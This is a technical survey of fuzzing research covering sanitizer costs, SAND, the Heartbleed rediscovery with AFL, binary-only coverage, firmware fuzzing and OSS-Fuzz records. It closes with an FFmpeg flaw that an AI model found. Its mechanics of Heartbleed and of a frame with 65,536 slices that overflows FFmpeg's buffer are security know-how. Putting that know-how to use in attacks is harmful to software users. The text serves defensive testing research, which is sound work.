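Part of the reason is that a fuzzing run may last less than a millisecond, so the time spent setting up and clearing away the sanitizer's tables matters much more than in a long benchmark. The MemorySanitizer results fit this explanation. The 12 programs ran between 410 and 2,964 inputs per second without sanitizers, but all of them ran between 35 and 45 with MemorySanitizer, as if each run had a fixed overhead of more than 20 milliseconds.

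Ba and Duck (2022), in *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors*, redesigned the memory checks to avoid a separate table. They measured a slowdown factor of 1.14 to 1.27 for their tool, ReZZan, and 2.36 for AddressSanitizer. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how a sanitizer is implemented, as well as on the rule it enforces.

Even the slower checks can help a fuzzer find more bugs in the same time. Kong and colleagues fuzzed the 12 programs with AFL++ for 24 hours, ten times in each set-up, and grouped the crashes by cause. Without sanitizers, AFL++ found 1.8 bugs per program in an average run. With AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer together it found 5.9, although it tried far fewer inputs. With MemorySanitizer it found only 2.0. The PDF tool pdftotext was an exception because all the bugs the fuzzers found in it cause a crash even without a sanitizer. There,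 AFL++ found more bugs on average with the faster, unchecked version (3.1) than with the checked one (2.5).

### Finding Heartbleed again

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is a read past the end of a buffer. The heartbeat feature lets one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender states how long the message is, and vulnerable versions of OpenSSL returned that many bytes without checking that the message was that long. A request that overstates the length rarely crashes the server.

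A year after Heartbleed became public, Böck tested whether AFL could find it with the help of AddressSanitizer (*How Heartbleed could've been found*, 2015). He tried to use only a set-up that someone unaware of the flaw might have chosen. AFL could mutate files but not network traffic, so he wrote a small program in which an OpenSSL client and server set up an encrypted connection by passing data in memory. The program saved each message to a file and could replace any message with the contents of another file.

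Böck gave AFL one seed, the client's genuine opening message. He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, supplied a dummy certificate, and used an encryption key too short to be secure, which made each run faster. He also had to raise AFL's time limit, and to disable its memory limit because AddressSanitizer reserves many terabytes of address space. AFL found the first crash after about six hours. AddressSanitizer's report showed a 32,768-byte read running past the end of a 17,736-byte buffer in the function that processes heartbeats.

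AFL was given no description of the heartbeat format and had to turn an ordinary opening message into a heartbeat request with a false length. But Böck had to know enough about the protocol to write the connecting program and choose which message to replace. He also removed the random numbers from OpenSSL so that the same input would always take the same path, though this made no noticeable difference to the time AFL needed.

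The experiment is weaker evidence because Böck was looking for a known bug. He also reports only one time-to-crash measurement and no comparison runs without coverage feedback or without AddressSanitizer, so the result shows that the combination can work but not how much each part contributed. Wheeler (2015) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Zalewski, AFL's author, was pleased with the result but said that he was always sceptical of such claims for other tools and ought to treat his own the same way. In an earlier message, he asked why nobody had tried this set-up before and whether it had been too hard to discover.

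Part of the answer is that the tools weren't ready. Böck recalls failing to combine an earlier version of AFL with AddressSanitizer, and he doubts that AFL could have found Heartbleed easily when the flaw became public. The connecting program was another obstacle. Arnold (2015) called storing network messages as files a clever idea, but argued that it would not extend far beyond the opening exchange of a few protocols.

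Fuzzing had helped to reveal Heartbleed the first time. The security company Codenomicon found it with a fuzzer built specifically for the protocol, and Neel Mehta of Google found it separately. AFL needed much less information about the protocol than Codenomicon's fuzzer did. Böck ran the same test on the latest version of OpenSSL and found nothing.

### Separating the search from the checks

Most inputs trigger no bug, so running sanitizers on all of them wastes time. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, only 1.3% of inputs triggered one. Their tool, SAND, fuzzes a fast build without sanitizers and passes selected inputs to separate builds that have them. This also lets one campaign use sanitizers that can't be combined in a single build.

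SAND selects inputs for sanitizer testing by their execution pattern, the set of edges they ran, ignoring order and hit counts. It runs an input on every sanitizer build if no earlier input ran exactly the same set. Suppose one input runs edges 1, 2 and 3, a second runs 3, 4 and 5, and a third runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. AFL would find no new edge in the third input, but SAND would check it because the combination is new. Use of freed memory often depends on such a combination, because one part of the program has to free the buffer and another has to use it.

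On average, about 2% of inputs had a "unique" pattern, meaning a new one. Kong and colleagues also report that 96.6% of bug-triggering inputs had unique patterns, but "unique" can't mean the same thing there. On the audio tool wav2swf, 7.3% of inputs triggered bugs and only 0.01% of all inputs had a new pattern, yet 100% of the bug-triggering inputs were reported as having unique patterns. In the 96.6% figure, "unique" probably means that no harmless input shared the pattern. If so, the figure supports the method, since SAND needs to check only one input from each group that triggers the same bug.

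SAND found 7.8 bugs per program in an average run, compared with 5.9 for AFL++ with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Over all ten runs it found 154 different bugs, including all 120 that the other set-ups found combined. More than three quarters of the 154 were undetectable without a sanitizer. But SAND also used MemorySanitizer, which the closest competitor did not, so the gain comes from a wider range of checks as well as from speed.

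SAND can miss a fault when harmless and harmful inputs run the same edges. In the earlier example of a program that copies a name with one call to an uninstrumented library, a 10-byte name and a 17-byte name can produce identical coverage. If the short name comes first, SAND checks it, finds nothing, and never checks the long one. Similarly, AFL++ with AddressSanitizer found one bug in the JavaScript interpreter mujs in every run, but SAND found it only in some, because harmless inputs sometimes had the same pattern as those that triggered the bug.

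SAND is now part of AFL++, where users can change the rule for choosing inputs. Kong and colleagues explain in AFL++'s documentation that including hit counts in the pattern sends 4 to 10 times as many inputs to the sanitizers. Checking only inputs that increase coverage, which is AFL's ordinary rule for keeping seeds, adds almost no overhead but missed about 15% of bugs in their tests.

Earlier, *PartiSan* (2017) had used a fuzzer's coverage record to decide during the campaign where to apply sanitizer checks. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) adopts SAND's separation for programs that run on graphics processors. The main benefit there is avoiding a conflict between the tool that records coverage on the graphics processor and the tool that checks memory.

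### Aiming at the checks

Sanitizer checks can also guide the search. A compiler adds them where a particular kind of error is possible, so a directed fuzzer can target their locations. *ParmeSan* (Österlund, Razavi and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea, and FishFuzz later used it.

ParmeSan compiles the program with and without a sanitizer and compares the results to find the sanitizer's checks. AddressSanitizer adds so many that aiming at all of them would amount to ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing, so ParmeSan discards most checks in code that ordinary inputs run often. It then favours branches close to the remaining checks, and traces which input bytes affect each branch so it can mutate them. It adds routes to its control-flow graph as it observes them, including the indirect calls that AFLGo's graph lacks.

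On known bugs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, ParmeSan was on average 37% faster than Angora, the fuzzer it extends, and 288% faster than AFLGo with the same goals. The comparison with Angora is more informative, because Angora also beat AFLGo on every bug without having any goals, so much of ParmeSan's lead over AFLGo must come from methods it inherited from Angora. By the time each fuzzer exposed a bug, Angora had covered 33% more branches than ParmeSan on average, so ParmeSan reached the bugs with less exploration. The measured times leave out ParmeSan's analysis of the program before fuzzing.

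In a further experiment, Österlund and colleagues changed only the sanitizer that supplied the goals and used the same sanitizers to detect errors in every run. TypeSanitizer, the third in the table, detects data that a program treats as the wrong type.

| Bug | Goals from AddressSanitizer | Goals from UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Goals from TypeSanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng, integer overflow | 11 hours | 32 minutes | 5 hours |
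| libxml2, buffer overflow | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| pcre2, use of freed memory | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| OpenSSL, Heartbleed | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The right goals made a large difference for the first two bugs and almost none for Heartbleed. To choose them, the user has to know which kind of error to look for. In a later comparison by Weissberg and colleagues, simple software metrics identified the code involved in crashes better than the presence of sanitizer checks did.

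### Faults that sanitizers miss

Serebryany and colleagues describe three kinds of invalid memory access that AddressSanitizer is meant to catch but can miss. A write at offset 500 of a 100-byte buffer may jump over the guard zone and land inside another valid buffer. If a program frees a buffer and then allocates and frees another 256 MB, the first buffer leaves quarantine, and a later use of it may touch new, valid data. The third kind of access starts inside a buffer and ends outside it. For example, a four-byte write at offset 6 of an eight-byte buffer runs two bytes past the end, but AddressSanitizer checks only the first shadow byte, which is 0, and allows the write. Serebryany's team did not fix this last problem because every solution they considered slowed down ordinary accesses.

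AddressSanitizer also checks only code that the compiler has instrumented, apart from some standard functions that it handles specially, so it can miss an error inside a closed-source library. Sanitizers may contain bugs too. *UBfuzz* (Li and Su, 2024) presents a tool for finding them.

A report from one sanitizer can also prevent another from detecting a fault, because the first report normally ends the run. *CombiSan* describes a sanitizer that looks for memory errors, uninitialised memory and undefined behaviour together, and analyses its findings only after the run ends. It detected 81 new bugs in ten programs that OSS-Fuzz tests daily. Existing sanitizers already cover these kinds of error, so the result suggests that even continuous fuzzing with the usual tools misses many detectable faults, though it does not show how many were missed because an earlier report ended the run.

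### General rules and correct output

Closing all these gaps would still leave faults that no general rule describes. A sanitizer's rule, such as staying inside a buffer, applies to almost any program, so developers can use it without explaining what their program is for. But because the rule is so general, it doesn't specify what a particular program should output. This helps to explain why AddressSanitizer exposed so few additional planted faults in Görz and colleagues' experiment.

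*Fix all the bugs*, a set of slides by Böck, describes an OpenSSL function for squaring large numbers that returned a wrong answer for about one input in 2¹²⁸. A wrong number can be stored in a correctly sized buffer without breaking any memory rule. AFL found this bug, but a tester has to supply an arithmetic check to recognise such an error, for instance that squaring a number gives the same result as multiplying it by itself.

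*SEMSAN* lets analysts write checks of this kind for whole systems. They can specify, for example, which changes to a file's properties or a process's privileges are unacceptable, and the tool monitors the operating system for violations while a fuzzer runs. It reproduced ten known vulnerabilities. However, someone who understands the system has to write the rules, and it is often unclear what the rules for a neural network's behaviour should be.

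## Measurements of coverage feedback without source code

In most of the experiments so far, a compiler inserted the instrumentation, which requires the target's source code. Companies often distribute programs and device firmware only as compiled machine code, called binaries. A fuzzer can get coverage from a binary if the tester translates the program while it runs, rewrites it in advance, or has the processor record its jumps. These methods differ in how much they slow the target down and how often they fail altogether.

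### Translation while the program runs

AFL's QEMU mode runs the target in QEMU, an emulator that translates machine code one basic block at a time into instructions for the host processor. A tester can therefore also run a program built for an ARM chip on an ordinary PC. No compiler has given the blocks random identifiers, so AFL calculates each one from the block's address in memory:

```
current_id = (address shifted right by 4) XOR (address shifted left by 8)
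```

It then updates the coverage map as usual. The shifts are needed because blocks often start at regularly spaced addresses, which would otherwise crowd the entries into some parts of the map. For a block at the hexadecimal address 401230, the first shift gives 40123 and the second gives 40123000. A 64 kB map uses only the last four digits, so the identifier is 0123 XOR 3000, or 3123.

QEMU starts slowly, so AFL clones a running copy for each input, as it does with ordinary targets. Translating a block for the first time is also slow, and a clone's translations are lost when it exits. Each clone therefore reports new blocks to the parent process, which adds them to a store that later clones inherit. AFL++'s *Technical Details* puts the resulting slowdown at roughly 2 to 5 times, compared with over 100 times for PIN, another tool that inserts code at run time.

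Nagy and Hicks (2018), in *Full-speed Fuzzing*, measured a larger slowdown. They used AFL to generate inputs for eight programs over 24 hours, then replayed the same inputs with different methods of recording coverage. On average, QEMU mode took 7.1 times as long as running the programs without recording coverage, while instrumentation compiled in from source took 1.36 times as long. The QEMU average would have been higher without the audio tool sfconvert, where over a tenth of the inputs reached the 500-millisecond time limit. These inputs took equally long with any method, so QEMU mode appeared to slow sfconvert by only 20%.

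### Rewriting the binary in advance

A tester can avoid translation at run time by inserting the instrumentation into the binary before fuzzing. This is difficult because a binary does not clearly separate instructions from data, no algorithm can recover the control flow of every binary, and inserting code can move other code that the program refers to by address.

*PeAR* (Charles, Oslington and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways around this problem. E9AFL and StochFuzz overwrite an instruction with a jump to the added code, which then jumps back. This fails if the instruction is too short to hold the jump. RetroWrite converts the binary into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, adds the instrumentation and assembles it again. It works only on position-independent programs, which can run at any memory address and carry information about the addresses they use. ZAFL translates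 the binary into an intermediate language, instruments it there and translates it back, but may fail on instructions it does not support.

Charles and colleagues built a rewriter, PeAR, which also reassembles the program but does not need position-independent code. They tried five rewriters on 25 FuzzBench programs and counted a failure if a tool produced no binary or one that crashed on harmless inputs. ZAFL succeeded on 23 programs, PeAR and StochFuzz on 22 each, afl-dyninst on 15 and E9AFL on two. PeAR needed hints from a person for two of its 22 successes, including the data-transfer tool curl, where it had mistaken tables of data for code.

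### Tracing by the processor

Some Intel processors have a feature, Intel Processor Trace (Intel PT), that can record a program's jumps as it runs. It leaves the binary unchanged and works inside an operating system's kernel, which AFL's QEMU mode can't test. *kAFL* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2017) used Intel PT to fuzz parts of the Linux, macOS and Windows kernels, and found flaws in the file-system drivers of all three. *PTrix* (2019) used Intel PT instead of QEMU to fuzz commercial programs.

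*kAFL* describes three kinds of packet in the processor's log. The first records whether the program took each conditional jump. The second gives the destination of each indirect jump, which the program calculates as it runs. The third, the flow-update packet, records where the program was when an event such as an interrupt diverted it.

The log is compact because it leaves out whatever a decoder can work out from the program. In the nested "bad!" program, the input "bill" passes the first check and fails the second, so the processor records two bits. Any other pair of checks could produce the same bits, so to find out which blocks ran, the decoder has to follow the machine code from a known starting point, using one bit at each conditional jump. This takes much longer than reading a table of counts.

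Nagy and Hicks estimate that Intel PT would add 19–35% to the running time of their programs. They based this on an earlier measurement by Zhang and colleagues, in which a fuzzer using Intel PT was about 7% slower than a fast version of AFL's compiler instrumentation. They converted that figure by scaling the overhead percentages instead of the total running times, so their range is only a rough guess.

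### Breakpoints that disappear once hit

Nagy and Hicks's own method avoids recording coverage for most inputs. They first ran AFL for an hour on each of the eight programs. With source instrumentation, AFL spent 92% of its time running and tracing inputs, and in QEMU mode it spent 97%. Only 62 in a million inputs reached new coverage with source instrumentation and 257 in a million in QEMU mode, so AFL discarded the coverage it had recorded for all the others.

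The tool UnTracer makes two copies of the target program. In the first copy, it overwrites the first byte of every block with a breakpoint, an instruction that interrupts the program. If an input reaches a breakpoint, UnTracer runs the input again on the second copy, which records every block that runs. UnTracer then restores the original bytes of those blocks in the first copy. Later inputs that reach only recorded blocks hit no breakpoints, so they run at full speed.

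| How coverage is recorded | Needs source code | Average running time (no recording = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation inserted from source | Yes | 1.36 |
| AFL's QEMU mode | No | 7.12 |
| Rewriting in advance with AFL-Dyninst | No | 6.18 |
| UnTracer | Partly | 1.003 |

An input that reaches new code takes about twice as long with UnTracer as with AFL-Dyninst, so the method depends on such inputs being rare. Nagy and Hicks calculate that UnTracer is faster than source instrumentation when fewer than 2% of inputs reach new code, and faster than the two binary-only methods when up to 50% do. In the 24-hour runs, fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs reached new code for seven of the eight programs.

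They also built UnTracer into QSYM, a fuzzer that combines mutation with constraint solving. In 24 hours, this version ran 616% more inputs than the QEMU version, about the increase expected from the table, and 79% more than the version with source instrumentation. Removing a 36% overhead can explain only part of the 79% gain. UnTracer may also have saved the time AFL spends clearing and comparing its coverage map after each run.

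UnTracer partly needs source code. Nagy and Hicks used the rewriter Dyninst for the second copy of the program, but it made the first copy too slow, so they added the code that clones the first copy while building the program from source. The 0.3% overhead therefore indicates what a good rewriter could achieve, but it is not a result for a closed-source program.

The breakpoints also record less than AFL's map. Suppose a program runs block A, sometimes runs block B, and always ends with block C. An input that takes the path A-B-C removes all three breakpoints. A later input that jumps straight from A to C uses a new edge but meets no breakpoint, so UnTracer doesn't detect it. A compiler can solve this by putting an empty block on the edge from A to C, but Nagy and Hicks knew of no way to do the same in a finished binary. UnTracer also doesn't record hit counts, although Fioraldi and colleagues'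 experiments suggest this may do little harm. Nagy and Hicks measured only speed, so their results don't show whether UnTracer's extra runs make up for the lost detail.

### Coverage reached with and without source code

Charles and colleagues compared the coverage that fuzzers reached on 20 FuzzBench programs, with ten 24-hour runs each. They divided each median result by that of AFL++ with compiler instrumentation. The "fast" version of PeAR handles many inputs in one process and reads them from memory instead of files. QEMU mode also had both features.

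| Program | QEMU mode | StochFuzz | ZAFL | PeAR | PeAR, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| curl | 96% | 77% | 94% | 93% | 98% |
| freetype2 | 67% | 58% | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| lcms | 33% | Failed | 74% | 33% | 53% |
| libpcap | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Average of programs it could run** | **88%** | **83%** | **90%** | **88%** | **90%** |

Three programs, freetype2, lcms and libpcap, account for most of the coverage lost in QEMU mode. On the other 17, QEMU mode averaged 97% of the coverage that AFL++ reached with source code.

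Slow execution can't explain the result on libpcap, a library for reading recorded network traffic, because the fast version of PeAR did no better there. Charles and colleagues offer no explanation. The gap may come from missing information about comparisons rather than worse edge coverage, if the compiler-built AFL++ also recorded the values the program compared, which PeAR's instrumentation does not do. Recorded traffic files begin with a fixed number, so a fuzzer without those values would face the same problem as with "bad!" in a single comparison.

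Charles and colleagues rank PeAR first among the rewriters, with 87.9% in its basic version against 85.2% for ZAFL. ZAFL's average includes a zero for a program it could not instrument. On the 19 programs both could handle, ZAFL leads by about 90% to 87%, mostly because of lcms. The selection also left out three programs on which PeAR failed and ZAFL succeeded.

PeAR's two extra features increased the number of inputs run per second about fourfold in the median program and 31-fold on curl, which is slow to start, but average coverage rose by only two percentage points. This is consistent with Böhme and Falk's rule that each doubling of effort adds about the same number of discoveries. The features also require some understanding of the binary, because the tester has to choose which function to repeat and write a short piece of code to pass it the input.

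The comparison included no blind fuzzer, so the 88% average does not measure how much of the benefit of feedback binary-only fuzzing keeps. If a blind fuzzer had reached 80% of AFL++'s coverage, for instance, binary-only feedback would have kept only 8 of the 20 percentage points that feedback added.

The experiment did not count bugs either. A tester without source code loses the sanitizers that a compiler inserts, which may matter more than losing some coverage. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, AFL++ found roughly three times as many bugs when AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer were used together. RetroWrite can insert sanitizer checks into binaries, and Charles and colleagues plan to add this to PeAR.

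### Firmware and simulated hardware

Embedded devices are harder to fuzz because their firmware expects particular hardware, such as sensors, timers and serial ports. Many of these devices also lack the features that other methods rely on. Cesarano and Natella tested a system for industrial PowerPC boards that had neither Intel PT nor a debugging interface. Existing rewriters did not support the processor either, so Cesarano and Natella built their tool, FuzzBox, on emulation.

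*EmbedFuzz* (Hofhammer, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the slowdown of emulation by running the firmware on a similar but much faster processor. It rewrites firmware built for small ARM chips to run as an ordinary Linux program on a larger ARM computer. When the firmware calls one of the chip maker's functions for controlling hardware, EmbedFuzz runs a replacement. The ten firmware samples in the experiment needed 49 replacements, about 1,000 lines of code in total.

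EmbedFuzz ran up to eight times as many inputs per second as two emulator-based fuzzers, Fuzzware and P2IM, on a computer that used about a quarter of the power of the Intel machine that ran the others. In ten 24-hour runs per sample, EmbedFuzz found seven bugs, Fuzzware eight and P2IM six. The count excludes bugs in the hardware functions that EmbedFuzz replaces. Fuzzware also uses symbolic execution to narrow down the values that the hardware might return, which may have helped it satisfy difficult conditions and apparently made up for its lower speed.

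Fuzzware does not simulate the hardware. When the firmware reads from a device, it supplies a value from the fuzzer's input, even if real hardware could never return that value at that moment. Ghinami, Pontes Tresolavy and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes*, instead connected AFL++ to a simulator with working models of the devices. Their tool sends the fuzzer's bytes to a simulated serial port or sensor connection, which then triggers interrupts as real hardware would. They compared the two approaches on four programs:

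| Program | Edges, Fuzzware | Edges, full simulator | "Unique" crashes, Fuzzware | "Unique" crashes, full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 1,500 | 2,100 | 14 | 1 |
| Serial-port relay | 600 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 |
| CAN network test | 3,100 | 1,800 | 876 | 1 |

CAN is a network that connects the electronic parts of a car. Ghinami and colleagues examined some of Fuzzware's crashes by hand, and every crash they examined was a false alarm. In some, the program had received messages that a real CAN controller would have filtered out. Fuzzware's higher coverage on this program probably includes paths that no real device could take, so higher coverage may indicate a worse test here.

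The simulator was about half as fast as Fuzzware. Its one crash on the CAN program was a real bug. The driver dropped overlong messages, which left the program waiting forever. Ghinami and colleagues could not check all 876 of Fuzzware's crashes, so they don't know whether some were real bugs that their simulator missed.

### What delay and noise cost

All these methods need a copy of the binary and control over the machine that runs it. Someone who can only send requests to a remote service can't use any of them and has to fuzz without coverage feedback.

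Slow coverage feedback only slightly reduces the coverage reached after a day, but it delays every discovery. It can also cancel the advantage over blind fuzzing. If the blind fuzzer ran at full speed, the 7.1-fold slowdown that Nagy and Hicks measured for QEMU mode would make the guided fuzzer take longer to find at least three of Cesarano and Natella's planted bugs, even though it needed fewer inputs. The comparison changes if the tester has to emulate the firmware anyway, because the blind fuzzer is then slow too.

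Measurement noise does more damage because so few inputs reach new code. Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs reaches new code, and measurement errors make 1 in 1,000 of the others appear to. The fuzzer then keeps about 11 of every 10,000 inputs, and ten of them are useless. A tester who has a device but can't read its firmware would face this problem when using the chip's power consumption, which varies with the instructions it runs, to estimate coverage.

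The fuzzer can remove most random errors by running each promising input again, which adds only about 11 runs per 10,000. Repetition does not remove errors that occur every time, such as the impossible CAN messages in Fuzzware's runs. Removing those required a more accurate model of the hardware.

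## Records of fuzzers in continuous use

The experiments described so far ran for hours or days on fixed versions of programs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has been fuzzing open-source projects since 2016, while their code kept changing. According to its project page, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025.

### How OSS-Fuzz works

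*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes how OSS-Fuzz works. A project's developers supply build instructions and the functions that pass generated bytes to their software. OSS-Fuzz builds the project, usually once a day, and a second system, ClusterFuzz, runs fuzzers such as libFuzzer and AFL on the build. ClusterFuzz also removes corpus inputs that add no coverage.

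When an input crashes the program, the service files a bug report automatically. It keeps the report private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days have passed. It also reruns the saved input on later versions, so it can detect a fix even if the developers don't report one.

Five months after the launch, Google (2017) reported that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. It often caught a new bug within hours of the change that introduced it.

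### When the bugs appear

In a paper posted while still under peer review, Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage reports. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, and its median after that was 2.19%.

The early peak suggests that many bugs were already there when the projects joined. It also fits Böhme and Falk's finding that each further discovery takes exponentially more effort. But discoveries continued even after 2,000 sessions. At one session a day, a rate of 2.19% means that about eight sessions a year find a bug in a typical project. Many of these bugs probably come from new code. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found.

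Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, measured the lifespan of bugs found by OSS-Fuzz. For 44,102 public reports, they searched each project's history for the change that fixed the bug, then for the earlier change that had probably introduced it. The median lifespan was 324 days, although developers fixed bugs a median of two days after OSS-Fuzz reported them. The researchers could trace only about 8,100 reports back to an introducing change, and their method can pick the wrong one.

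*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), by Ding and Le Goues, found a median of five days between a bug's introduction and its detection. This is compatible with the 324-day figure because the study took its dates from OSS-Fuzz's own reports, which can't date a bug to before the first version OSS-Fuzz tested. The 324 days include time before some projects had joined OSS-Fuzz, so they don't measure how long the fuzzer took to find the bugs.

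### Whether coverage rises first

Shirai and colleagues also compared each project's line coverage before and after a session. They could match only 5,465 of 49,470 bug reports to a coverage report for exactly the same version of the code.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

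If 2.19% of all sessions find a bug, these shares imply a rate of about 5% when coverage rises, 3% when it falls, and under 1% when it stays the same. Losing coverage can't help a fuzzer find bugs, so the likely cause of both is a change to the program, which can introduce a bug and move coverage in either direction. Shirai and colleagues also suspect large code changes. Since OSS-Fuzz records coverage once a day, the data don't show whether coverage rose before the fuzzer found the bug.

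The long-term trend is also ambiguous. Median coverage across all projects rose with the number of sessions (rank correlation 0.96). But when Shirai and colleagues calculated the correlation within each project, the median was 0.006. For the encryption library mbedtls, the correlation was −0.99, because the library kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed almost constant. Part of the overall rise may come from a change in the sample, since only long-standing projects have thousands of sessions.

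### The Linux kernel

syzkaller is Google's grey-box fuzzer for operating-system kernels. Its inputs are short programs made of system calls, the requests by which ordinary software asks the kernel to open a file or send data. People write descriptions of the calls and their arguments, and syzkaller generates and mutates programs that fit them. A service called syzbot runs it continuously on current kernels and sends the developers its reports.

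Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in Linux, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. The median time to a fix was 38 days for Linux and under 20 days for the other systems. Many of the bugs violated debugging checks and assertions that kernel developers had written into the code. Syzbot's success therefore depends partly on people who understood the kernel well enough to state what should always be true.

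Kernel crashes can also be hard to reproduce. Ding and Le Goues cite another report, on continuous fuzzing of Linux kernels for business customers, in which fuzzing found 132 bugs but only 41 could be reproduced.

### Blind fuzzing at scale

Two years before AFL appeared, Google fuzzed Adobe's Flash Player, which it shipped with the Chrome browser. Google's *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes a campaign based on corpus distillation. Google downloaded 20 terabytes of Flash files from the web and used 2,000 processor cores for a week to select about 20,000 of them by coverage. The same cores then spent three weeks mutating those files, for instance by flipping bits. The account does not mention using coverage during this search.

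The campaign produced about 400 distinct crash signatures. Adobe initially reduced these to 106 security bugs and later found more duplicates among them. Its update contained about 80 code changes. Nobody determined how many of the crashes an attacker could exploit. The three weeks of mutation used about 115 years of processor time, or almost a year and a half per code change.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) used no coverage feedback in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*. In 2020 they repeated the classic tests of Unix utilities with files of random characters and randomly chosen command-line options. As in the original tests, they counted only crashes and hangs as failures.

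| System | Utilities tested | Utilities that failed | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) | 9% in 1995 |
| macOS | 76 | 12 (16%) | 7% in 2006 |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) | – |

The new inputs were as large as 100 MB, compared with a maximum of 100 kB before, so the increase doesn't establish that the software got worse. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs larger than 100 kB. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) reports a rerun of the original tools on Ubuntu 18.04, the Linux release Miller and colleagues used, in which only two of 81 utilities failed. Input size and the choice of utilities may account for much of the difference between the two Linux results.

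Very simple inputs triggered some of the failures in 2020. The parser generator bison hung on a file containing a single carriage return because of a bug from 2012. Bugs in four other utilities went back to 1994. Miller and colleagues conclude that regular random testing could have caught such faults much earlier.

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used random inputs and AFL++ to test ten Linux utilities, each in a released version and a version that AI agents had written from its documentation. Random inputs exposed seven distinct crashes and AFL++ exposed ten, with no overlap. AFL++ also found seven hangs, including all four that random inputs found.

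The lack of overlap is weak evidence about feedback, because the two set-ups delivered input differently. Three of the seven crashes from random inputs were in less, a text viewer that needs a terminal, which the random tests simulated and the AFL++ set-up could not. Another three were in libedit, a library for editing commands as a user types them. AFL++ also had valid seeds and dictionaries of useful words, which the random tests lacked.

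### Why the records cannot isolate feedback

Feedback alone does not explain the difference between 80 code changes in Flash and 50,000 bugs in OSS-Fuzz, because Flash is one program, while OSS-Fuzz tests many programs that keep acquiring new bugs. The computing resources also differed. Google's fuzzing cluster had grown to over 25,000 cores and 2,500 targets by 2019, according to the abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *ClusterFuzz* (2019). An even split would give each target about ten cores for years, whereas Flash had 2,000 cores for a few weeks.

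The other conditions differ too. OSS-Fuzz builds its targets with sanitizers, which the account of the Flash campaign doesn't mention. Project developers write entry points for OSS-Fuzz and can supply seeds. The totals also count different things, since one code change can fix several reported bugs.

None of these records includes a control group. To create one, Google could switch off coverage guidance on a random selection of machines and give them the same targets, starting seeds, sanitizers and running time as the rest. Comparing projects inside OSS-Fuzz with projects outside it would not be enough, because projects that join tend to be widely used and may already be tested and reviewed more carefully.

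### A flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers missed

The records list what fuzzers found, so evidence of what they missed must come from elsewhere. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

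*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the flaw. The video format H.264 divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. While decoding a block, FFmpeg sometimes uses pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice, so it keeps a table of every block's slice number.

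Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Ordinary frames have only a few slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes the last slice, its number matches the marker for "no slice yet". FFmpeg then treats a block outside the frame as a real neighbour, writes past the end of a buffer, and crashes.

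The comparison gives the right answer for every frame with fewer than 65,536 slices, so a fuzzer can run it many times without exposing the flaw. Edge coverage also gives almost no reward for adding slices, because hit counts of 200 and 60,000 can both fall in AFL's top bucket. A frame with 65,536 slices also makes a long file, and AFL favours short ones. PerfFuzz, which rewards higher counts, might have moved toward the flaw step by step.

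Carlini and colleagues confirmed their FFmpeg findings with AddressSanitizer, so a fuzzer using the same sanitizer should have reported the invalid write if it had ever generated such a frame. The oracle was therefore probably not the obstacle here, whereas it was for most of the planted faults that AFL++ executed but did not detect.

The figure of five million is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't identify the tools or explain how it counted. The technical account of the flaw doesn't repeat the figure. If the line runs once per block and the figure counts every execution, five million is not many. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 8,000 blocks, so about 600 frames would reach that total.

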